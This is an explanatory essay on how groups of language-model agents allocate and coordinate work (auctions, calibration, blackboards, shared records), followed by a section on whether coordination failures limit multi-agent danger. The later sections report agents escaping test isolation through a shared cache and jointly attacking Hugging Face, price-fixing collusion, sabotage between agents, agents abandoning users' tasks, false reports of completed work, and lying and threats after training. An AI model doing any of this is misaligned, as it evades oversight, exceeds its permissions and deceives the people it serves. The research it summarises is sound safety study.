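*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes rules by which computers in a network can hand each other work. Each computer can manage one task while working as a contractor on another, so the network needs no permanent manager.

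Smith's example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, and others have processing power but no sensors. Node 25, a processing node, needs sensor data from its area:

1. Announce: Node 25 sends all nodes a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Bidders must have a sensor and be in area A.
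2. Bid: Each eligible sensor node compares the announcements it has received and bids to the nearest manager just before the deadline. Node 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors, S1, S2 and T1.
3. Award: Node 25 picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a good mix of sensors. It gives node 42 a contract to supply data from S1 and S2.
4. Report: Node 42 sends its results, either in stages or all at once.

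Node 42 could also split its task and announce the parts, which would make it a manager too. If no node bids, the manager can ask the other nodes whether they are busy, are ineligible or prefer other tasks, and then wait or relax its conditions.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts these steps for language-model agents, whose bids contain an estimated completion time, a confidence level and the resources they need. In the bakery group, an agent that notices the order form needs a database could announce that task, and exactly one agent would then be responsible for it. But the protocol doesn't help agents notice tasks, so if none of them thinks of placing a test order, no one will announce it.

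### Why the cheapest bid can be a poor choice

Suppose two agents each have to do one of two tasks, at these costs:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 5 |

A manager that accepts the lowest bid first gives task 1 to A, which bid 1. That leaves task 2 for B, which bid 5, for a total of 6. If B does task 1 for its bid of 2 and A does task 2 for its bid of 2, the total is 4. A is better at both tasks, but using it saves 3 on task 2 and only 1 on task 1, so the group should give it task 2. The loss from accepting the lowest bid first has no upper limit. If B had bid 100 for task 2, the total would be 101, while the best assignment would still total 4.

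One solution is to collect all the bids and compare complete assignments. Ten agents and ten tasks can be matched in over 3.6 million ways, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. Prices can also solve the problem. Adding a fee of 2 for using A makes task 1 cost 3 with A and 2 with B, while task 2 costs 4 with A and 5 with B. Task 1 then correctly goes to B and task 2 to A, as they would with any fee between 1 and 3.

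In Smith's protocol, a manager may award a task as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid. This saves time but allows the mistake in the example. Bids are also binding, so a node that has bid on several tasks may win them all and have to work through them one by one.

### How well agents predict their own success

Even the best allocation method can assign tasks badly if its estimates of what each agent can do are wrong. It is easy to check whether a sensor node has a particular sensor, but a language-model agent's ability to fix a bug has to be guessed. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that such agents' skills are often hard to quantify and their results uncertain, which makes their bids hard to judge.

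In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) measured how accurately six models predicted whether they would solve each of 93 software problems in one attempt and how many tokens they would use.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 77% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
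| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66% | 80% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 75% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Only the two Claude models predicted their results better than a forecast that gave every task the same average chance of success, and the margin was small. For the other four models, a manager would have learned more from the model's past success rate than from its bids.

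Some of the token estimates may have been too low because the prompt apparently didn't tell the models that they could run tests and revise their work during the actual runs. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate their own limits more accurately.

These errors have a large effect on bids. If an agent pays for its own tokens and a penalty when it fails, the lowest payment at which it breaks even is

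bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

where p is its predicted chance of success. With a penalty of $2 and tokens that cost $0.10, Gemini's average prediction leads to a bid of $0.26 and GPT-5.2's to a bid of $1.32. Yet both models solved 81% of the tasks, which would justify a bid of about $0.61. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions in which a model won if it bid less than a random price between $0 and $1. Gemini won 85% of them and GPT-5.2 won 5%.

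They also ran a live market in which the six models bid for 50 of the tasks. If the winner failed, a different model got a second attempt. The market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone in the same harness. To find out whether the bidding or the variety of models had helped, they replaced the auction with a single model that assigned the tasks. It solved 27, while a second run of the market solved only 23. The two market runs differed by six tasks, so differences of a few tasks mean little, but there is no sign that bidding worked better than having one model assign the tasks.

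Giving each model a summary of its past results before it bid raised the market's score to 28. In the larger prediction test, a similar summary reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success from about 11 to 6 percentage points.

### Correcting the bids

An auction makes overconfidence more harmful because it picks the agent that promises the most. An agent that solves 80% of tasks and says so will lose to one that solves 60% and claims 90%.

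Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, correct each model's stated confidence before they compare bids. They use results on other tests to learn how often a model is right when it states a given confidence. If a model is right 60% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, the auction treats its 90% as 60%. The auction then subtracts an amount for cost. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the correction.

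| Test | Strong single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

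The auction did worse than the single model on four of the five tests when it used raw confidence. With the correction, it did better on all five, but some of the gains are less impressive than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so 3.8 points is about one problem. The MMLU-Pro result apparently relied on feedback from the correct answers. Without that feedback, the auction scored 70.7, compared with 70.0 for breaking the questions into steps without an auction.

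The clearest gain was on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it. Auctions therefore seem most useful when agents have different strengths. Copies of one model with the same information would tend to submit the same bid, so a random tie-break would decide who gets the task. This still prevents duplicate work, but a lock does the same with fewer messages. Copies could make useful bids if they had different information, for instance if only one bakery agent had read the error log.

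### Choosing agents by their results

A system can rely on agents' past results instead of correcting their predictions. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its agents rate their confidence before each task and pass on those they doubt they can do, while the system tracks their success rate on each type of task.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents bid for the right to act without estimating their chance of success. Each agent has instructions for its work, a condition for when to offer to act, and a fixed bid. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose condition is met wins the right to act and pays the agent that acted before it, or the system if it is the first.

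Suppose a planner bids 3, a solver bids 5, and a correct answer earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives 5 from the solver, for a profit of 2. The solver pays that 5 and receives the reward of 10, for a profit of 5. The planner profits when another agent builds on its plan, even though nobody has rated the plan. The system removes agents that run out of money and makes altered copies of the rich ones. It sets a new agent's bid just above its rivals' so that the agent gets at least one chance to act.

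In the best-known result, a group of Llama 3.1 agents, each limited to short outputs, averaged 43.9% on mathematics problems after practice. A single agent running the same model without that limit scored 51.9%. The group did better than the single agent in its best run, improving from 15.9% to 57.0%.

The financial research results are stronger evidence for the method. The group averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. The group's average fell to 48.0% without the auction, to 33.5% without altered copies of successful agents, and to 26.0% without new agents to replace failed ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from improving the set of agents over time rather than from the auction. Only one agent acts at a time, so the results also don't show how agents could divide work in parallel. According to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), the researchers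 have yet to compare such groups with a single model on equal computing budgets.

Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony-Coord*, use a router that learns which agent to choose for each part of a job. It first makes a shortlist based on the agents' stated capabilities, past success and recent reliability. From the shortlist, it picks the agent with the highest value of

predicted reward + β × uncertainty

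where β controls how willing the router is to experiment. Suppose β is 1. An agent with a predicted reward of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.75, while a less familiar agent with 0.60 and 0.20 scores 0.80 and gets the task. The router then updates its predictions with the result.

Across three question-answering tests, Symphony-Coord scored 8.5 to 33 percentage points higher than single agents. Its average lead over the best competing multi-agent system was only 1.0 to 4.7 points. Symphony-Coord can run several attempts and vote on the answer, which may explain some of its lead over single agents.

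A router needs feedback on whether an agent succeeded, but outside a test the right answer is often unknown. Symphony-Coord therefore gives agents a bonus when they agree with the group's vote. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this can reinforce errors the agents share, so they limit the bonus. The router is also a kind of manager, even though the agents carry out their tasks independently.

*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses both bids and reputation to allocate tasks. In a simulation with 20 agents and 100 tasks, agents' skills matched their tasks better over successive rounds. A few agents did most of the work at first, but reputation later spread it more evenly. A simulation can't show whether real agents would bid as sensibly as the simulated ones.

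### Blackboards and traces

Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program described in 1980, coordinated its parts through a shared record called a blackboard. The blackboard held the current state of the solution, specialist modules watched it and added partial solutions, and a control mechanism decided which module should act next (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*). For example, one module might suggest words that fit the sounds, and another might rule out those that made no sense together.

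The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate nest building without a plan. The building material one termite deposits attracts further deposits, so the unfinished nest guides the work.

Each method demands something different from language-model agents:

| Method | What agents must do |
|---|---|
| Contract Net or auction | Predict their ability and costs, then deliver what they promised |
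| Blackboard | Read the board in time and recognize when they can contribute |
| Traces in the environment | Respond sensibly to the state of the work and leave traces that are accurate |

Agents can use traces without being told to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), two of four agents each held half of a computation. Agents that could write to a shared store coordinated through it, although nobody had told them to collaborate or mentioned that the store was shared. The study also describes a July 2026 incident in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared software cache as a message board.

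Salemi and colleagues tested a blackboard on questions that required finding the right files in a large collection. Each helper agent covered one group of files. The main agent posted requests on the blackboard, and helpers replied if they judged that they could contribute. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system averaged 28.5% across three tests, compared with 24.0% when the main agent chose which helpers to ask. With Claude 4 Opus, the averages were 31.4% and 27.6%.

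The helpers had an advantage here because they knew their files better than the main agent did. But the blackboard system cost about 1.8 times as much per question, and the study doesn't show how assigned helpers would have done with the same budget. The main agent also stayed in charge of the whole job. The system in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) keeps some central control too. Its agents communicate only through the board, but a language model picks which one acts next.

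Coding agents at the consultancy Thoughtworks started using a blackboard by accident. Edwards-Alexander (2026), in *An Accidental Blackboard*, recounts how, in four days, ten engineers used agents to build a system for managing airline disruptions. The agents kept their plans in the repository and constantly merged each other's changes. When one marked a line of its plan as in progress, others left that line alone. Once the work was finished, agents that depended on it could see that it was done and read notes on how.

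The constant updates overloaded the automatic checks on the code, so the engineers told the agents to share changes less often. The agents then no longer got steady updates on each other's progress. Edwards-Alexander doubts he could reliably get agents to coordinate this way again and recommends keeping the blackboard separate from the code.

### A record of claimed and finished tasks

Sarkar's system, grite, stores such a record inside the code repository. In the simulation mentioned earlier, Sarkar compared 32 scripted agents under three conditions:

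| What the agents had | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | New tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.3 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.8 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.0 |

Locks alone don't prevent repeated work because an agent releases its lock when it finishes, and another agent can then do the task again. In a separate run with more competition for tasks, agents with locks repeated finished tasks 180 times, compared with 36 times without coordination. Sarkar explains why locks don't eliminate repeats, but not why agents with locks repeated tasks more often.

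The drop to 0% follows almost directly from the rules, since the scripted agents always checked the record and skipped finished tasks. Language-model agents may check the record too late, as the CORAL agents did, or they may ignore a lock, which grite can't prevent. Sarkar hasn't yet tested the system with language-model agents.

Records also go out of date. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), on agents that coordinate through a blockchain, warns that an expired task still marked as open can waste agents' effort indefinitely. Ants avoid this problem because their scent trails evaporate. The paper suggests giving each entry a deadline or gradually reducing the reward for an old task. Grite's locks also expire, so an agent that crashes can't hold a task forever.

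Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, tested traces that fade by having small language models schedule meetings over five days. The system scored each two-hour block for problems such as double bookings, the agents proposed changes to the worst blocks, and the system kept only changes that improved the score. It solved 48.5% of the schedules, compared with 11.1% for agents that discussed the problem and 1.5% for a version with central control. The system solved 29 of 30 easy schedules when old scores faded and 26 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

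This is weak evidence for coordination through traces. The centrally controlled version was a single agent that changed one block at a time, and it used about 38,000 tokens per attempt, while the winning system used 617,000. The winning system also solved 25 of 30 easy schedules whether it had one agent or four. Its success probably came from trying many changes and keeping the good ones.

### Unclear tasks and unfinished work

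Smith's announcements worked partly because their conditions were easy to check. He let users decide what an announcement should contain, but that decision is harder for work such as software design. If a bakery agent announces "build the order form", the agent that wins the task may build a good form that sends the wrong fields to the database. A complete announcement would have to specify the fields, and the agent writing it would have to do much of the design work first.

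Smith recommends his protocol for large, fairly independent tasks. Zhou and colleagues likewise merge closely linked steps before the auction. They also limit plans to four steps because they found that errors were more likely to spread through longer plans. Both measures reduce handovers but leave less work to divide.

A winning bidder may also fail to complete the task. In Smith's protocol, the manager detects the failure and announces the task again. Detection is easy if the contractor has crashed, but a language-model agent may report work that it hasn't done, as some *CooperBench* agents did. The manager therefore needs a way to test the result.

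Fradkin and Krishnan's market tested every solution and fined bidders whose solutions failed, with larger fines for those who had stated more confidence. A fine deters a company because the company wants to keep its money, but there is little reason to think a language-model agent does. Fines may still have an effect if the agent reads its record and bids more carefully, or if the system gives less work to agents with many fines.

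When a bidder failed, the market reassigned the task to a different model. A group of identical agents can't do this, so any replacement is likely to share the failed agent's weaknesses.

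## Do coordination failures make groups of AI agents less dangerous?

Agents that duplicate work, argue over procedure and leave faults for others to fix are less likely to succeed at large projects, including harmful ones such as a long attack on a company's computers. Poor coordination might therefore protect people for as long as it lasts.

### The argument

The argument assumes that the most harmful projects have many parts that depend on one another, and that groups of agents do badly on such work. There is good evidence for the second assumption. Mediratta and colleagues' parallel agents satisfied contradictory programming requirements about a quarter as often as a single agent did. *TeamGym* (2026) tested eight models on decisions based on legal, financial, medical and software material, and found that spreading the decisive facts over several agents, rather than giving them all to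 one, lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), which tested 13 models in a game, also found that playing as a team lowered performance.

How much this matters depends on the task, as Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, show mathematically. Suppose one agent needs a fact from each of the other N − 1 agents, and each transfer succeeds with probability q. The agent gets all the facts with probability q^(N−1), which falls as the group grows. If any one agent can succeed alone, with probability p, the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies instead, and the group's chance rises with every agent added. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the results are:

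| Agents | One agent needs a fact from every other agent | Any one agent can succeed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 34% |
| 16 | 21% | 81% |

Poor coordination protects people only from projects like those in the middle column.

*Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* discusses a related argument by the economist Robin Hanson. People can stage coups too, but rivals and institutions usually keep them in check, and Hanson finds it implausible that AI systems would naturally band together to defeat such checks. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that they would. A critic in the discussion objects that some researchers who expect gradual AI progress still worry about coups, and that Hanson doesn't say which of their premises is wrong. The coordination experiments test whether AI systems can join forces, but this dispute is mostly about whether they would want to.

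Even if both assumptions are right, a badly coordinated group may still do more harm than a single agent, although it is less capable than a well-coordinated group. Coordination failures also don't prevent a harmful project that one agent can finish alone, and single agents are taking on longer and longer jobs.

### Harm that needs little coordination

Finding security flaws closely matches the right-hand column of the table. The results can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. In Anthropic's bug-finding experiment, described earlier, the group of 45 agents found 266 flaws, using about 102,000 tokens per flaw, while the independent agents found 21, using about 310,000 per flaw.

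Much of this difference came from the group's freedom to search outside the core directories, where it found about half of its flaws. If we count all of the group's tokens but only the flaws it found inside the core directories, it used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. The remaining gap could be due to chance, because the other side found only 21 flaws.

The yields were probably similar because a flaw is usually in one piece of code, so an agent reading that code can find it without help. The agents also couldn't damage each other's work much. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which reports were new and valid, so a duplicate report wasted some tokens but didn't spoil the other findings. The choice of model seems to have mattered more. A group running on Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Mythos Preview found only 41 flaws.

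Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, thinks the bug-finding experiment understates what attackers gain from coordination. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, he argues that agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond, and that agents can learn what to look for from each other's discoveries. The experiment had no defenders and measured only the number of flaws. But if coordination matters more in real attacks, coordination failures should also hinder attackers more, so his point partly supports the argument that these failures make groups of agents less dangerous.

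Agents can also act together without being good at teamwork. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Fixing prices this way is much easier than building software together, because each agent only has to copy a number.

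Copies of one model may act alike even without a number to copy. In a repeated game in which each agent could cooperate or betray the others, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. The tendency that makes copies duplicate work could also lead many of them to misbehave at once. Anderson considers this a neglected danger because something in a shared environment could trigger the same harmful behavior in many agents that have no common plan.

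### Failures that cause harm themselves

The argument for safety is about groups that fail at something harmful. Groups can also cause harm by failing at something harmless. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups go wrong:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although some could have done better without making any of the others worse off.
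- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in the pricing experiment.

Miscoordination can be dangerous even when every agent means well. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules, one to move right for emergency vehicles and the other to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is a very old model. Stronger models might work out what the other driver is doing, but they would have little time to discuss it.

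SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the 2010 "flash crash" as an example from before language models. Escalating interactions between automated trading programs contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The programs presumably had different owners and goals, so in Hammond and colleagues' terms this was closer to conflict than to miscoordination.

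Anthropic produced a small-scale failure of this sort with a job queue. Several agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly flooded it with automatic requests, some sending 30 per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to ask more often, but their combined requests made the system nearly useless. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, though it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

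Another of Anthropic's experiments gave three copies of a model incompatible goals. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time, and recorded four outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
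| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| No settlement | The conflict was still going on at the end |

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, but in some of the Mythos runs the agents agreed to a truce only after one had won by force. Agents on every model sabotaged each other at some point.

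None of the three tasks was harmful, and an agent working alone would have had no other agents to fight. The damage came from the agents' failure to find out what the others wanted and reach an agreement. Stronger models were better at making peace, but Anthropic points out that they can also be quicker to use force. A truce is also not always what the users would want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them. In many other truces, the agents asked for a human to step in.

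Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies the same reasoning to much more powerful systems. It argues that failed bargaining between them could be catastrophic even if each system faithfully served its developers, and that people can't safely rely on the systems to solve this problem themselves.

### When a group is more effective and less ethical

In the sepsis experiment described earlier, agents with narrow duties neglected the safety of the whole program. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already studied this kind of problem, using groups with assigned roles, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The groups worked on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting proposals based on conduct for which US regulators had taken action against companies, and the other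 two were the sepsis and news programs.

Groups running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Single agents refused to write a proposal more often, and refusals earned a perfect ethics score, which explains part of the ethics gap. But 78% of that gap in the consulting tasks remained when the researchers left out the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a group or a single agent had written them also found the groups' work less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave groups an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

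The transcripts suggest that poor coordination made the groups more harmful without making them less productive. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered ethics. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the concerns, then left those agents out of later emails and finished the proposal without them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a plan that promoted misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

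The researchers repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5. The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

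With the newer model, the ethics gap nearly closed on two kinds of task and stayed the same on the third. On those two, the groups' business advantage also disappeared. This suggests the groups had done better at business mainly by acting less ethically, rather than by being more skilled.

The improvement didn't last in later models. Srinivasan and colleagues, whose teams worked somewhat differently, found large gaps on the sepsis task with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for group work. So groups aren't always less ethical, but testing a single agent doesn't show how a group will behave.

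### Is the limit lasting?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable, because those problems come partly from the agents' goals. If they are right, the coordination failures that protect people will become less common, but agents will still conflict and collude, which is more dangerous.

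The evidence so far is mixed on whether better models coordinate better. Newer models merged far more of their code in Anthropic's game-building experiment, but most did so by keeping to their own files. Anthropic writes that nothing suggests these failures are permanent or that they will go away on their own.

The July 2026 incident in OpenAI's security tests, mentioned earlier, showed that a group of agents can be dangerous even when it coordinates badly. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and that 700 of them worked together on an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had given them roles. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents divided the work among themselves but also got in each other's way. They had misunderstood how OpenAI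 would score their tests, so the attack didn't improve their results, but it still gave them access to another company's systems.

Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, says that another jump of this size in cooperation between agents, among other respects, could lead them to try to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody knows how far one of them would have got alone. But the incident is strong evidence against relying on poor coordination for safety, because a group with no manager and obvious coordination problems still carried out a large attack.

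People can also supply the structure that a group lacks, as Cursor did when it split its agents into planners and workers. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger example, in which agents solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once. The agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started.

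OpenAI's researchers split the agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. They later used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. OpenAI doesn't describe how the 10,000 agents divided the work within their group, or how a smaller group would have done. The model was also new and unusually strong. Still, a very large joint project succeeded with a fairly light structure.

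Someone with harmful aims could organize agents in a similar way. Anderson cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers used Claude to divide the work among several agents. Those agents didn't have to decide for themselves who should do what.

### Training for teamwork

Developers can also train agents to coordinate. Jha and colleagues trained groups of four copies of a small model, with no leader and no roles. Every agent received the same reward:

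R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. A group that succeeds with half of its tokens therefore earns 0.875, and one that fails earns nothing.

In one task, each agent received a number, and the group succeeded if any agent submitted all the numbers in order. After training, groups succeeded 93% of the time. When the researchers instead rewarded each agent only for its own correct list, groups succeeded 13% of the time. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so under individual rewards agents learned to wait for the others' numbers, and many stopped sending their own.

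The other task was to find the exit in a branching set of rooms, which any agent could do alone. Agents that couldn't send messages tended to try the first door on the list, so they did worse when the exit lay behind the third. Agents that could send messages claimed different branches and entered nearly half as many rooms in common. Taking away the messages lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones in this task, because reports from other agents helped each agent find the exit for itself.

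The trained groups also beat the alternatives with more than four agents, but at 16 agents every method did poorly on the number task. The study covers two simple tasks, with one training run per condition. It shows that agents can learn to coordinate without roles, but not that they can learn to build a browser that way. *TeamGym* similarly found that rewarding only a team's final decision improved the decision and the agents' communication.

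In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, on a wider range of work. One agent acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists, so these groups did have roles. After training, the groups beat a single agent on 12 of 16 tests and scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16. Two other models did worse on most tests when they used the same software, which suggests that the training helped, not just the software.

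However, most of the gain came from extra computing. A single agent given the same number of tokens achieved about four fifths of it, though it took about three times as long. The groups had no advantage on the programming tests, where the parts of a job often depend on each other. The argument for safety relies on this kind of work, so training hasn't yet removed the limit.

Training for teamwork may also lead agents to cooperate when they shouldn't. OpenAI believes the forbidden communication in the July incident resulted from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Anderson warns that training agents to resist others has dangers too. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. These behaviors disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

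Zarov and colleagues tested how their training affected safety. In their scenarios, no agent took part in a cyberattack or an attempt to take control from humans, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But as training continued, agents became less likely to tell a human about the attack or the takeover attempt. They also reported the falsified document less often at first, though this later recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, and they plan to test whether rewarding it helps.
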